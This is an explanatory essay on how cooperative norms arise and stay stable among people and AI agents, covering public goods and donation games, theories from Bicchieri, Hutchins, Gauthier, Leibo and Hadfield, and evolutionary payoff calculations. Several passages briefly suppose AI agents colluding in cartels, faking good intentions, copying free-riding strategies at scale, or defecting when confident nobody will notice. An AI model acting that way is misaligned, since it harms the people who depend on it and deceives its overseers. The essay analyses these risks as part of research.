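# How Cooperative Norms Arise and Last in Populations of Humans and AI Agents

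## Cooperation problems, norms and what makes a norm stable

A cooperative norm is a shared rule to cooperate in situations where each party could do better by leaving the burden to others. Paying taxes and keeping promises are familiar cases. Philosophers, economists and biologists have long studied how such norms arise among people, mostly with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The subject now includes AI agents, software that makes decisions which would otherwise need human judgment. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, give the examples of programs that allocate energy across a power grid, coordinate traffic or trade in a market. A mixed population is a group in which people and AI agents interact and affect each other's results. The practical question about any such group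 is whether a cooperative norm will arise and last.

### Three games

The public goods game puts the problem into numbers. Four players receive 100 tokens each, and each decides how many to pay into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.5 and shares it equally among all four, whatever each of them paid. (Mutzner and colleagues put three people and one computer player into exactly this game.)

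A token in the pot becomes 1.5 tokens, and a quarter of that, 0.375, comes back to the player who gave it. The giver is therefore 0.625 worse off, while the group as a whole is 0.5 better off. If each player gives either everything or nothing, the results are these:

| Players who contribute all 100 | Each contributor ends with | Each free-rider ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 150 | – |
| Three | 112.5 | 212.5 |
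| Two | 75 | 175 |
| One | 37.5 | 137.5 |
| None | – | 100 |

A contributor who stops contributing moves from the middle column to the right-hand column one row down, and gains 62.5 tokens in every case. Each player therefore does better by keeping the tokens, whatever the others do, but if all four keep them, each ends with 100 when they could have had 150. This makes the game a social dilemma, which requires a multiplier between 1 and the number of players. Below 1, contributing reduces the total, and above 4, a player would profit from contributing even if no one else did.

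The donation game reduces this problem to two players. Each chooses simultaneously whether to give the other a benefit b at a cost c to itself, where b is larger than c. If both cooperate, each gets b − c, and if both defect, each gets nothing. If only one cooperates, that player gets −c and the other gets b. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, these payoffs are 2, 0, −1 and 3. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) point out in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* that this is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma. In any prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator gives the highest payoff, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating with a defector. The donation game is special because cooperating always costs c, whatever the other player does.

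*Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* treats the public goods game as the donation game with more players. The numbers above support this, since a player who contributes 100 tokens loses a net 62.5 and gives 37.5 to each of the three others, or 112.5 in all. Most of what is true of one game therefore applies to the other.

### Why a convention keeps itself and a cooperative norm does not

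An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The outcome need not be good. In the public goods game, the only equilibrium is for everybody to keep their tokens.

Driving is a different sort of problem. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) gives the simplest version: two drivers each choose a side of the road, and each gets 1 if their choices match and 0 if they do not. There are two equilibria, everyone on the right and everyone on the left, and it hardly matters which one a country has. The philosopher David Lewis built an account of convention on cases like this in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes a convention in Lewis's sense as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. It perpetuates itself because a driver who expects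 the others to keep right already has a selfish reason to do the same, which is to avoid a crash.

Expecting others to contribute to the pot gives a selfish player no such reason. The largest payoff in the whole table, 212.5, goes to the player who free-rides when everybody else contributes. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, adds a difference in who bears the damage. A stranger who bows where everyone else shakes hands suffers some embarrassment and costs the group next to nothing. A free-rider in the public goods game takes 37.5 tokens from each of the other three, which gives them a motive to object, and that is where sanctions come in. (Usage does vary. The economist Robert Sugden counts some habits of returning favours as conventions too, although they solve no coordination problem in Lewis's sense.)

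### The two expectations

A cooperative norm requires a second kind of expectation that a convention does not. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defined social norms in a 2006 book chapter, *The Rules We Live By*. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it applies to a certain kind of situation and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (the empirical expectation) and that enough others think they ought to follow it (the normative expectation). The normative expectation is enough for some members, but others will conform only if they also believe that people may reward or punish them.

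The preference is conditional, which distinguishes a norm from a habit. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and expect one another to, but each of them would still wear a coat if everyone else stopped. The definition also allows a norm to exist when hardly anyone is seen following it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Ik, a starving people of hunter-gatherers, mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. An observer who counted returned favours would have found very few and missed the norm that explained why the Ik worked at night. The beliefs can also be false, so a practice that most members of a group privately dislike can survive as long as each member thinks the others approve.

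So investigators cannot tell from a record of behaviour alone whether a norm exists. They need to change what members expect of one another and see whether behaviour changes too. Bicchieri treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions to act, which need not be conscious. On this reading, investigators can apply the definition to a software agent without first deciding whether it has a mental life, because they can change what the agent is told about the others and observe what it does.

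Bicchieri's central claim is that a norm changes the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player might get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the player who cooperated gets 0. For someone who holds the two expectations, guilt, a likely fine or the loss of others' goodwill lowers the payoff from cheating a cooperator. If that payoff falls by more than 1, cooperation becomes the best reply to cooperation, and the dilemma becomes a coordination game similar to the driving game, except that one of its two equilibria is better for everybody. Bicchieri's own ranking goes further and puts cheating a cooperator below mutual defection, which in this example requires a fall of more than 3.

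The worse equilibrium is still possible, however. If nobody expects cooperation, nobody has a reason to offer it, and a population can stay in that state even when a good norm is available. The account does not explain how a population reaches one equilibrium or the other, a gap that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) acknowledges.

The two expectations appear in behaviour as conditional cooperation, which means contributing more when others contribute more and less when they contribute less. Mutzner and colleagues cite experiments since 2000 in which people tended to do this in public goods games. The best-known conditional rule for two players is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates if and only if the other player cooperated last time.

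Conditional cooperation can sustain a norm or erode it. Suppose three players give all 100 of their tokens in the first round and afterwards match the group's average from the round before, while a fourth never gives anything. The first-round average is 75, so the three each give 75 in the second round, then about 56, then about 42. By the tenth round they give 7.5 each. One free-rider is enough to cause this decline, even though the other three follow a reasonable rule and have not become selfish.

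### Four meanings of "stable"

Claims that a norm is stable can mean quite different things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

| What "stable" means | Test |
|---|---|
| Nobody gains by deviating alone | Change one member's behaviour, hold everyone else's fixed, and compare that member's payoff before and after. |
| Rare rivals cannot spread | Give a small share of members a rival behaviour and compare their average payoff with the majority's. |
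| The population recovers after a shock | Push a set share of members off the norm all at once, let everyone adjust, and see whether cooperation returns to its old level. |
| The norm outlasts changes of membership | Replace members with newcomers until none of the founders remains, then measure cooperation again. |

By definition, no one in an equilibrium can gain by deviating alone, but this is a weak test of stability. In a population where everyone plays the repeated donation game using tit-for-tat, a lone defector loses by defecting if the rounds go on long enough. But a member who cooperates unconditionally earns b − c in every round, the same as the tit-for-tat players, so nothing stops unconditional cooperators from becoming common by chance. Once they are common enough, a free-rider can gain by exploiting them.

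The biologist John Maynard Smith framed a stricter condition that rules out this kind of drift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) defines a strategy as evolutionarily stable if, against every possible rival, either it earns more against itself than the rival earns against it, or the two tie and it earns more against the rival than the rival earns against its own kind. Equivalently, any rival that makes up a small enough share of the population earns strictly less than the majority. Tit-for-tat fails because it ties with unconditional cooperation on both counts. "Evolution" here need not involve genes; the arithmetic is much the same when people copy whoever is doing well.

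Recovery from a shock also depends on how big the shock is and how members revise their behaviour afterwards. In the driving game with random encounters, keeping right has the higher payoff as long as more than half the drivers do it. If drivers gradually switch to whichever side has the higher payoff, they will all return to the right after a shock that moves 40 per cent of them to the left, but a shock that moves 60 per cent will end with everyone on the left. Both equilibria withstand a lone deviator and a small group that drives on the other side. Cooperation in the one-round prisoner's dilemma does not withstand even a few defectors. In the encyclopedia entry's model, a behaviour spreads when its payoff exceeds the population's average, so any share of defectors, however small, grows until no cooperators are left.

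When people call a norm stable without saying more, it is useful to take them to mean that it resists rare rivals and recovers from small shocks. Neither property guarantees that the norm will survive a change of members. Jacobs and Campbell tested this in 1961 with a norm of judgment rather than cooperation. They planted confederates in small groups to report exaggerated estimates of a visual illusion, then gradually replaced the members, so that newcomers who had learned the exaggeration passed it on to later newcomers. *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* reports that in every experimental condition the estimates decayed sharply towards what people report when left to themselves. That norm was arbitrary and had nothing to support it once the confederates were gone, so a useful norm might well last longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes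 a harsher case, an imagined community of strictly honest people who meet a single dishonest arrival with hostility or exclusion. If a large band of thieves arrives instead, everybody's expectations change and the honest members lose their reason to be honest.

Bicchieri also calls a norm stable in a looser sense if most of the population keeps obeying it and the breaches that occur do not threaten it. This definition describes a norm's past fairly well, but it does not show how large a disturbance the norm could withstand.

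### What AI agents change

All four tests were developed for creatures that exist as separate individuals, learn slowly and need each other. AI agents can differ from such creatures in several ways.

The most obvious difference between people and AI agents is that agents can be copied. A person who discovers that free-riding benefits them adds only one free-rider to the population, whereas an operator with a free-riding program can run a thousand copies of it by the next morning. A norm's ability to resist any rival strategy used by less than 5 per cent of the population gives it little protection if copying introduces a rival at 30 per cent.

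Agents may also share one origin, so that a single developer update changes them all. Testing whether one agent gains by deviating alone is then the wrong test, because the agents would deviate together. Doing so can raise or lower their earnings, as the public goods game shows. Suppose one owner runs several of the four players and cares only about their joint earnings. With two players, each token contributed returns 0.75 to the owner, who still earns more by free-riding. With three, it returns 1.125, so the owner earns more by contributing. If three copies stop contributing together, each ends with 137.5 tokens, down from 150.

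Jacobs and Campbell's newcomers joined people who already followed the norm, but a company that swaps one model for another overnight may replace every AI member of a population at once, leaving no older AI members for the new ones to learn from. Reputation also becomes less reliable, since an agent with a bad record can reappear under a new name. *Cooperative Infrastructure*, a unit of an online course from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes reliable identity for agents as one proposed remedy. It would let others avoid agents that have a history of bad behaviour or no verifiable identity.

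It is also uncertain whether people will hold normative expectations of machines. Bicchieri remarks in *The Rules We Live By* that it makes no sense to resent a computer for malfunctioning, though it may make sense to resent the seller. If people feel that way about AI agents, they will direct any disapproval at the company behind the agent rather than at the agent itself.

The most fundamental change is that an AI agent may not need what people can give. In the donation game, each side wants the other's help, and conditional cooperation works because withholding that help hurts. Suppose people's help is worth less to an AI agent than the cost c of helping them. The agent is then worse off under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection, so it faces no dilemma, and a threat to stop cooperating gives it no reason to cooperate.

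An investigator judging a real mixed population starts by writing down who gives up what, and for whose benefit, and which of the four kinds of stability is in question. A calculation can then show whether the norm could hold under those payoffs. If it could, simulated agents can show whether the norm arises without being built in, provided that somebody checks that the result is not just an artefact of the set-up. Experiments with people come next, followed by deliberate disturbances, including changes in the share of AI agents. The investigator doesn't have much evidence for choosing how to enforce the norm, or for deciding that no norm will become established, until these steps are done. All of this depends on whether parties who disagree about what is valuable can come to share rules at all, so that question has to be addressed first.

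## How norms could arise without agreement on values

Two people can keep the same rule for different reasons. If one shopkeeper refuses stolen goods out of religious conviction and another for fear of the police, both help sustain the norm against dealing in them. Several researchers hope that people and AI agents could come to share rules this way, without anyone first having to write down a complete account of human values. They disagree about where the rules would come from. The main proposals are competition between groups that follow different rules, bargaining among self-interested agents, precedent combined with approval and disapproval, and institutions that decide what is acceptable. Anyone testing whether a norm can arise needs to know which proposal they are testing, because evidence for one may not bear on another.

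### Competition between rules

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry argues in his theory of morality as cooperation that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. He uses game theory to distinguish these problems, and from them predicts that people will regard obligations to family, group loyalty, reciprocity, bravery, respect, fairness and property rights as moral. A society that faced one of these problems but treated its solution as wrong, or as a matter of taste, would count against the theory. So would strong moral feeling about conduct unrelated to cooperation. Food taboos and dress codes are hard for the theory to explain unless they help the group indirectly, for instance by showing who belongs to it.

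DeLesley Hutchins (2024), in *Morality as Cooperation Part II*, proposed applying Curry's theory of human morality to AI. In this scheme, agents selfishly pursue different goals, but nearly all of them can use money, computing power and freedom from interference, so they have something to gain from one another. Each agent also follows a moral code, which forbids some actions and requires others but leaves the rest to the agent's own strategy. Agents with opposed goals can therefore accept the same code.

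Hutchins's example has three agents, each with a goal and a code for how it may pursue that goal. One wants to turn the universe into paperclips and accepts no limits on how it does so. A trader wants profit and sells only at prices the buyer agrees to. A conservationist wants to preserve biodiversity by any non-violent means. The paperclip maker's code fails because it permits killing and subjugating other agents, which gives the others good reason to band together against any agent that follows it. They can do so without deciding whether paperclips are worth less than wildlife, and the paperclip maker can avoid their opposition by changing its code while keeping its goal. The other two codes also need revision, because the trader's allows monopoly and false advertising, and the conservationist's allows theft and hacking an election. Hutchins expects the revisions to end in a code that gives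 each agent as much freedom to pursue its goal as the others' freedom allows. The trader might then sell steel to the paperclip maker, and the conservationist would be unable to stop the sale.

Agents eliminate bad codes by asking "what if everyone did this?", a test that comes from Immanuel Kant and that philosophers call universalisation. An agent first judges a particular act by how it affects the agent, so a rival's death may seem welcome. It then generalises to a simple rule about acts of that type. Finally, it asks what would happen to the group if all members could act that way in similar situations. People seem to reason like this. According to the Centre for Human Progress' project description, *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), work by the psychologist Sydney Levine found that even young children make moral judgements consistent with this test. AI models may be less consistent.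 The same description cites a 2026 test in which four leading models changed a moral judgement in up to 22 per cent of cases when the order of the considerations changed.

Universalisation has two weaknesses as a source of norms. First, it identifies a good rule but gives a selfish agent no reason to follow it. Free-riding in the public goods game fails the test, but a lone free-rider still gains by it. Hutchins therefore writes enforcement into the code, as a duty to detect and punish breaches. Second, whether an act passes the test depends on how it is described. Selling steel passes easily, but may fail if described as selling steel to a firm that is about to level a forest. Hutchins prefers rules simple enough to communicate and leaves agents to negotiate the details. He also concedes that such thought experiments are prone to error and wishful thinking.

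For that reason Hutchins wants to supplement them with simulation. Each simulated agent would be born into a group with a fixed code of rules, written in a formal language so that a program could detect every breach. Agents would learn by trial and error to do as well as possible for themselves, and some would learn to exploit gaps in the code. The codes would change more slowly, as those of successful groups survived and spread in slightly altered forms. Hutchins sees this contest between rules and the agents who exploit them as the main appeal of the simulation, because developers who try to constrain AI systems face the same problem.

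Hutchins predicts that the surviving codes will be stable and familiar, with bans on harming others, protection of property, honesty and some form of policing. The proposal would face serious doubt if repeated runs ended in codes with nothing in common, or if agents found loopholes as fast as the codes closed them. Even if the prediction held, the simulation could show only which codes last, not whether agents would negotiate their way to one, because the experimenter assigns each group its code to save computation. The simulation also needs many groups, whereas a single worldwide population of people and AI agents has no rival populations to outdo it or to copy from.

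### Bargaining among self-interested agents

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from self-interest alone. His rational agent is a "constrained maximiser", who sometimes gives up a gain to act on terms close to those rational bargainers would have agreed to. The agent does this even in a single encounter, where no one can retaliate later. The disposition benefits the agent because other people can partly see it, and they refuse to cooperate with anyone who lacks it.

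A donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3 shows how much depends on how well agents can read one another. Suppose players meet at random, and half are constrained maximisers while the other half always defect. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise both defect. If constrained maximisers mistake a defector for one of their own 20 per cent of the time, they average 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.7 per encounter, and defectors average 0.5 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.3. If they make the mistake 50 per cent of the time, the averages become 0.55 and 0.75, so defectors do better. On this account, cooperation should rise and fall with agents' ability to read one another. Agents who could read each other perfectly and still defected would be evidence against it. AI could make cooperation more or less likely, since other programs might inspect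 an agent's code, but an agent might also be better than any person at faking good intentions.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that a hypothetical agreement need not bind anyone. He imagines an eccentric who offers someone ten million dollars to press a button that will make them want to tear out a handful of hair whenever anybody shouts "Eureka!". Pressing the button is sensible, but tearing out the hair when a housemate later shouts the word still looks foolish, so a disposition can be worth acquiring without being worth acting on. Gauthier's position is even harder to defend, because the bargain whose terms people are supposed to keep never took place. People would have agreed to many different things in other imaginary situations, and Gauthier has to explain why this agreement binds a selfish agent and the others do not.

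Gauthier replies that a real bargaining session is impossible, and that keeping to its likely outcome brings society as near as it can get to a voluntary association. Carlsmith points out that this will appeal to people with liberal ideals, but an egoist need not share them. Carlsmith partly accepts a more practical defence, that agents who recognise each other as fair bargainers can go straight to a reasonable outcome and avoid the losses of a conflict. The objection is also weaker against agreements that the parties actually made. Software agents could perhaps negotiate before every joint task, and the only remaining question would be why they should keep their word.

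Carlsmith's other objection is that self-interest is the wrong reason to be moral. If an egoist beats up a homeless man for fun, Gauthier's theory treats it as a complicated mistake about the egoist's own welfare, like saving too little for retirement. Most people think it is wrong because of what it does to the man. Carlsmith once found this objection nearly decisive but has since softened. Gauthier wanted a morality that would bind even those who care about nobody else, and such agents can only be moved by reasons that refer to something they do care about. People who already care about others still have that reason to be moral. Gauthier also expected concern for others to grow out of successful cooperation, as it does among members of an orchestra, though Carlsmith notes that this relies on human psychology and may not carry over to other kinds of agent.

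The objection about motives does not show that a norm will fail to arise. It does suggest where to look for breaches, because an agent that cooperates only for its own advantage should defect when it is confident that nobody will find out. (Carlsmith's further objection, about those too weak to be worth bargaining with, depends on how power is distributed.)

### Precedent, approval and disapproval

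Hutchins and Gauthier both start with agents who know what they want, then look for rules that such agents would accept. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, reverse the order in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). They argue that societies work despite deep disagreement about goals because they have ways of preventing and settling conflicts, and that a shared sense of what is appropriate is one of the most important.

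*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version of the theory. In it, an agent decides what to do by answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person such as I do in a situation such as this? The agent answers by completing a pattern, much as a language model continues a text. In the paper's example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She is hungry and remembers that she likes apples, so she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would influence her more than Bob's request, and she would recall it in many more situations.

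The modeller does not have to specify how much an apple is worth to Alice. Her tastes come from her experience and culture, and they can change. Norms come from the same source. Leibo and colleagues define a convention more broadly than Lewis does, as any pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent. A norm exists when people in a community of strangers customarily approve of some conduct or disapprove of its opposite. On this account, values are largely a product of norms, so agreement on values cannot be a condition for having norms.

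Leibo and colleagues object that modellers have to choose payoffs with little to guide them, and that small changes in the order of those payoffs can reverse the result. This objection applies to Bicchieri's account of how a norm changes a game. In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, a fine of 1.1 for cheating a cooperator removes the dilemma, but a fine of 0.9 leaves it in place.

Their own theory has to explain five facts about human norms: they vary with context, their content is often arbitrary, people follow them mostly without thinking, they can change quickly, and approval and disapproval sustain them. It implies that changing players' role or setting should change what they do even if the payoffs stay the same. Its proponents say that pattern completion can also account for incentive effects, since an agent may have learned that calculating the best return is proper in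 a market, for example. So even players who responded only to the payoffs might not refute the theory. The proponents' case against rival theories is based on simplicity. If a theory can accommodate either result, neither result tests it, so an investigator should get its supporters to predict in advance how a particular set of agents will behave.

The theory also assumes that its agents have already absorbed a culture, and the authors accept that it explains less about how culture first came about. It can explain how norms persist, combine and change in a population of people and language models, but not how they would arise among agents that had learned nothing from anyone.

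Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*. They reject the assumption that well-informed and unbiased agents would eventually agree on values, which they call the axiom of rational convergence. People disagree on whether fairness means equal shares, shares according to need, shares according to effort or respect for rank, and more education does not seem to resolve the disagreement, but they can still live under the same courts. Some accept a ruling they dislike because they think the procedure is legitimate, some fear the police, and others go on as before out of habit. This kind of agreement is much less demanding than the one Gauthier's bargainers reach, but it is also less reassuring, because coercion and habit can sustain an unjust arrangement as well as a just one.

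### Institutions that classify conduct

Disapproval can sustain a norm only if enough people disapprove of the same things. Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast developed a theory centred on this requirement. *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, applies the theory to AI agents.

Hadfield and Weingast ask why ordinary people take the trouble to punish, and how they come to punish the same conduct, whereas most theories of norms try to explain why people comply. Punishment here means anything that leaves the offender worse off, including mockery, criticism and refusing to do business. People may punish because they have an innate taste for it, because others would disapprove if they did not, or because it signals that they still support the existing order. Once punishment is predictable, self-interest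 is enough to make people comply.

A classification institution, a shared source of judgements about which acts are punishable, makes punishment predictable. In the public goods game, a free-rider gains 62.5 tokens. If each of the other three players imposes a loss of 21 tokens, the free-rider loses 63, slightly more than the gain. But if one of the three thinks keeping one's tokens is acceptable, the total penalty falls to 42 and free-riding is profitable again. The judgement that free-riding is wrong therefore has to be shared, though the three players can have different reasons for it.

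The institution may be as simple as campfire talk that settles into a pattern. As groups grow and their members become more varied, Hadfield argues, disputed cases multiply and people need an identifiable authority, such as elders or a court, to decide them. Members can coordinate their punishment on an authority's rulings only if the authority has certain attributes, including stability, generality, clarity, neutrality and impersonal reasoning. These are close to what lawyers call the rule of law, but Hadfield and Weingast derive them from what keeps punishment coordinated, without assuming that the rule of law is good. A group with such an authority can also change its rules without collapsing. For example, seat belts became compulsory for drivers from one year to the next without disrupting society.

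The theory predicts that a new ruling from a recognised authority will change what people punish, even before it changes what they privately think. It also predicts that enforcement will weaken when two rival authorities rule on the same conduct. A group that kept punishing consistently while its members followed contradictory authorities would be evidence against the theory. But the institution that classifies conduct can be wholly implicit, so a defender of the theory could always claim afterwards that one existed. A fair test therefore has to identify that institution before the experiment begins.

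The theory requires AI agents to have what Hadfield calls normative competence, the ability to work out from observation what a community punishes. *Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025) illustrates this with a robot that has learned to carry boxes across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward does not take vases into account. A human worker paid the same per box would walk round the vase, because the worker can imagine being fired or ridiculed for breaking it.

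*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija et al., 2026) tested whether language-model agents have this competence. A newcomer joined two other agents in debating difficult exam questions. The two established agents followed a hidden norm and replied "No response." whenever the newcomer broke it, which deprived it of their reasoning and lowered its score. The 48 norms were pointless, such as replacing "because" with "brimble", so that the newcomer could not have learned them in training. With only a memory of the last ten debates, newcomers largely failed to learn the norms, even when a leading model produced their answers. They did better with an added component that inferred the norm and edited their messages, though results varied widely by norm type and model.

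When the established agents also had harmless quirks, newcomers copied those along with the rule. In one case the rule was to include a particular symbol, and the newcomer concluded that it also needed a triangle, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The copying continued when the experimenters penalised it. Wynn and colleagues conclude that these agents imitate well but do not distinguish the rules a community enforces from its habits. This weakness would matter in a mixed population, where newcomers need to make that distinction. The experiment only tested newcomers joining a group that already had a norm, so it leaves open whether such agents could create one.

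Pointless rules also help distinguish the four proposals. Suppose that contributors to a common pot must begin every message with a nonsense word, which takes a little time. If competition between groups decides which rules survive, groups that drop the word should gradually outdo those that keep it, unless it does some hidden good. Self-interested bargainers would have no reason to agree to the rule. If precedent and disapproval are enough, the rule should last as long as people frown on those who omit the word. Hadfield's theory implies that the rule may be useful because it is pointless. Each time members enforce it, they see that the others are still willing to punish, so a group with many such "silly rules" may hold together better.

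### Where values come back in

The phrase "without a theory of values" can mean that the members of a population don't need a shared theory of values to keep a common rule. All four proposals make a reasonable case for this. The phrase can also mean that an investigator can set up a test and call the result good without relying on any view about what matters. This second claim is much harder to defend, because at least three of the investigator's choices depend on values.

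One choice is what to count as a payoff. Suppose the four players' common pot pays for a factory that pollutes a village downstream. Contributing is cooperation if the payoffs include only the players' tokens, but it may be collusion if they also include the villagers' health. The Centre for Human Progress warns that AI agents able to bargain with one another could form cartels in this way. Leibo and colleagues avoid explicit payoffs, but someone still has to decide what a simulated Alice remembers and which culture's texts her model is trained on.

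The approach also leaves open who belongs to the group. "What if everyone did this?" can't be answered until someone decides who "everyone" is and whose losses count. The conservationist in Hutchins's example lost out because animals and forests were not among the agents whose freedom the code protected. Hutchins accepts this point in *Morality as Cooperation Part III*, which also discusses how the scheme could fail when AI agents become powerful or self-sufficient. Including animals would be better for them but might be worse for people, and asking what is best for the group can't settle whether to include them, because the answer depends on who is already in the group. Hutchins would like the group to be as large as practical but cannot derive that from first principles. The essay presents this as progress because it reduces the problem of aligning AI to deciding who counts, though that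 decision is still about values.

The measure of success also affects which code is chosen. Suppose four members of a group end up with 10, 10, 10 and 2 under one code, and with 7 each under another. The first code has the higher average, 8 against 7, but the second is far better for the worst-off member. Hutchins ranks codes by the expected benefit to an individual, which is the average if that individual is equally likely to be in any of the four places. An investigator who ranked codes by how fast their groups grew, or by how long they lasted, might choose differently.

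Gauthier tried to keep such choices out by basing everything on the bargainers' own preferences. But the outcome of a bargain depends on what each side can fall back on, and Gauthier restricts that with a rule called the Lockean proviso. Roughly, it forbids people who want to cooperate from making one another worse off than they would have been with no contact, except to avoid becoming worse off themselves. Carlsmith doubts that purely selfish agents would all commit to this in advance, and if they would not, the proviso is a moral assumption.

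Leibo and colleagues hold that no standpoint is free of norms, including norms about what counts as a good argument, so they would not regard any of this as a discovery. For them, the useful question is "how can we live together?". They defend even the condemnation of war crimes as a principle that protects peaceful coexistence, not as a timeless truth. Their position is consistent, but preferring coexistence to conquest is itself a value. They also acknowledge that a shared sense of what is appropriate can stabilise bad behaviour.

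Hadfield addresses the difficulty most openly. The theory of what makes an order stable assumes only that agents pursue their own ends. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a democratic order as a stable order whose institutions reflect the equal worth of all and answer to the people they govern. The theory can therefore explain how an order lasts without implying that it should, and the preference for democracy is a separate commitment. Asked whether AI agents should be allowed to change human norms, Hadfield replied that people should settle this through their institutions, and that getting AI to follow those institutions came first. Levine and her collaborator Michael Muthukrishna take a similar approach in their project at the Centre for Human Progress. Since a lasting norm can be bad, they plan to judge the norms their agents settle on against explicit standards of fairness.

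Language models also bring in values through the human writing they learn from. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep mobile phones. Researchers in 2016 thought the difference would be hard to specify, but a modern language model can already tell the two kinds of object apart. This helps people who want well-behaved agents, but it makes the origin of norms harder to study. If a hundred language-model agents begin to share a resource fairly, they may have worked out a rule together or they may be repeating what people have written about sharing. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reports that researchers have no agreed framework for studying how norms arise autonomously among such models. It proposes identifying norms by behaviour first and leaving the mechanism open until a norm has been found. This order is sensible,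 provided nobody treats the behaviour as evidence of the mechanism behind it.

Hadfield answers that inherited norms are useful but soon go out of date. Expectations about wearing masks changed within weeks during the COVID-19 pandemic, and an agent that relied on what it had learned beforehand would have kept getting them wrong. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield had already argued that AI needs to be able to read a community's norms, whatever those norms are. An agent with that ability could fit into any community, including one with cruel rules, so somebody still has to decide which communities it should join.

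Language models inherit norms from human text, and how much this matters depends on the claim being tested. Testing whether cooperation can arise without human values requires agents that never learned from human text. But if the claim is only that a norm will hold among people and today's language-model agents, researchers can treat the inherited norms as a feature of the population and test whether they last when breaking them is advantageous.

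## Calculating whether a norm can hold in a mixed population

Whether a norm lasts when breaking it is advantageous depends partly on the payoffs, which an investigator can calculate before recruiting anyone. If a lone free-rider would earn more than the members who keep the norm, and members tend to switch to whatever earns more, the payoffs will not sustain the norm. It would have to survive on habit or goodwill, and an expensive experiment is unlikely to show otherwise. The calculation is better at ruling out norms than at confirming that they will last, because a norm that passes could hold once most members followed it, but the population might never reach that point.

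### How successful behaviour spreads

The method comes from evolutionary game theory. Each member of a population follows a strategy, such as always defecting, and earns a payoff by playing a game with the others. Occasionally, a member observes another and may switch to its strategy. Members copy higher-earning strategies more often, and as those strategies spread, they change what every other strategy earns.

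Many models of mixed populations use the same copying rule. A member who earns f₁ and compares itself with another member who earns f₂ switches to that member's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(f₂ − f₁))). The number β, the intensity of selection, measures how much the difference in earnings matters. If the other member earns one unit more, the first switches 52 per cent of the time when β is 0.1, 73 per cent when β is 1, and almost always when β is 10. Under weak selection (a small β), a strategy that earns less than the alternatives can survive for a long time and may even take over by luck, while under strong selection it disappears quickly.

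In a well-mixed population, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If the population is large, defectors in the one-round donation game always get c more than cooperators, so cooperation dies out as players copy those with higher payoffs.

Networks can change this, because cooperators who are neighbours mostly help one another. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, shows that in a large network under weak selection, unconditional cooperation can spread if b/c is greater than the number of neighbours each member has. This condition is demanding, since even four neighbours are too many when the benefit is three times the cost. Most norms in large populations need other support, such as the prospect of meeting again or of being recognised.

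### Meeting again and being known

Suppose two players repeat the donation game, and after each round there is a chance w that they will play another. They play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, so two tit-for-tat players earn (b − c)/(1 − w) each. A defector who meets a tit-for-tat player gains b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat therefore resists rare defectors if

(b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b.

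With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, tit-for-tat can withstand defectors only if the chance of meeting again exceeds one third. If the chance is 0.5, tit-for-tat players earn 4 from each other and a defector earns 3. If it is 0.2, they earn 2.5 and the defector still earns 3. Nowak treats this condition as necessary for any cooperative strategy, because if tit-for-tat cannot withstand defectors, nothing else can. Meeting the condition does not guarantee cooperation, because a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses 1 in the first round and cannot recover it, however long the game lasts.

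The same threshold appears when players learn from their own experience instead of copying others. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that bring higher rewards become more likely. The agents give a reward in the next round γ times the weight of a reward now, so γ plays the same role as w in the calculation. A strategy that cooperates until its partner defects, then always defects, is stable if γ > c/b. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates after rounds in which both players did the same thing and defects after rounds in which they differed. It needs γ > c/(b − c), or one half in the example, but it recovers better from mistakes. Tit-for-tat is not stable among these learners, because a tit-for-tat player's partner does just as well by always cooperating, and learns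 to do so.

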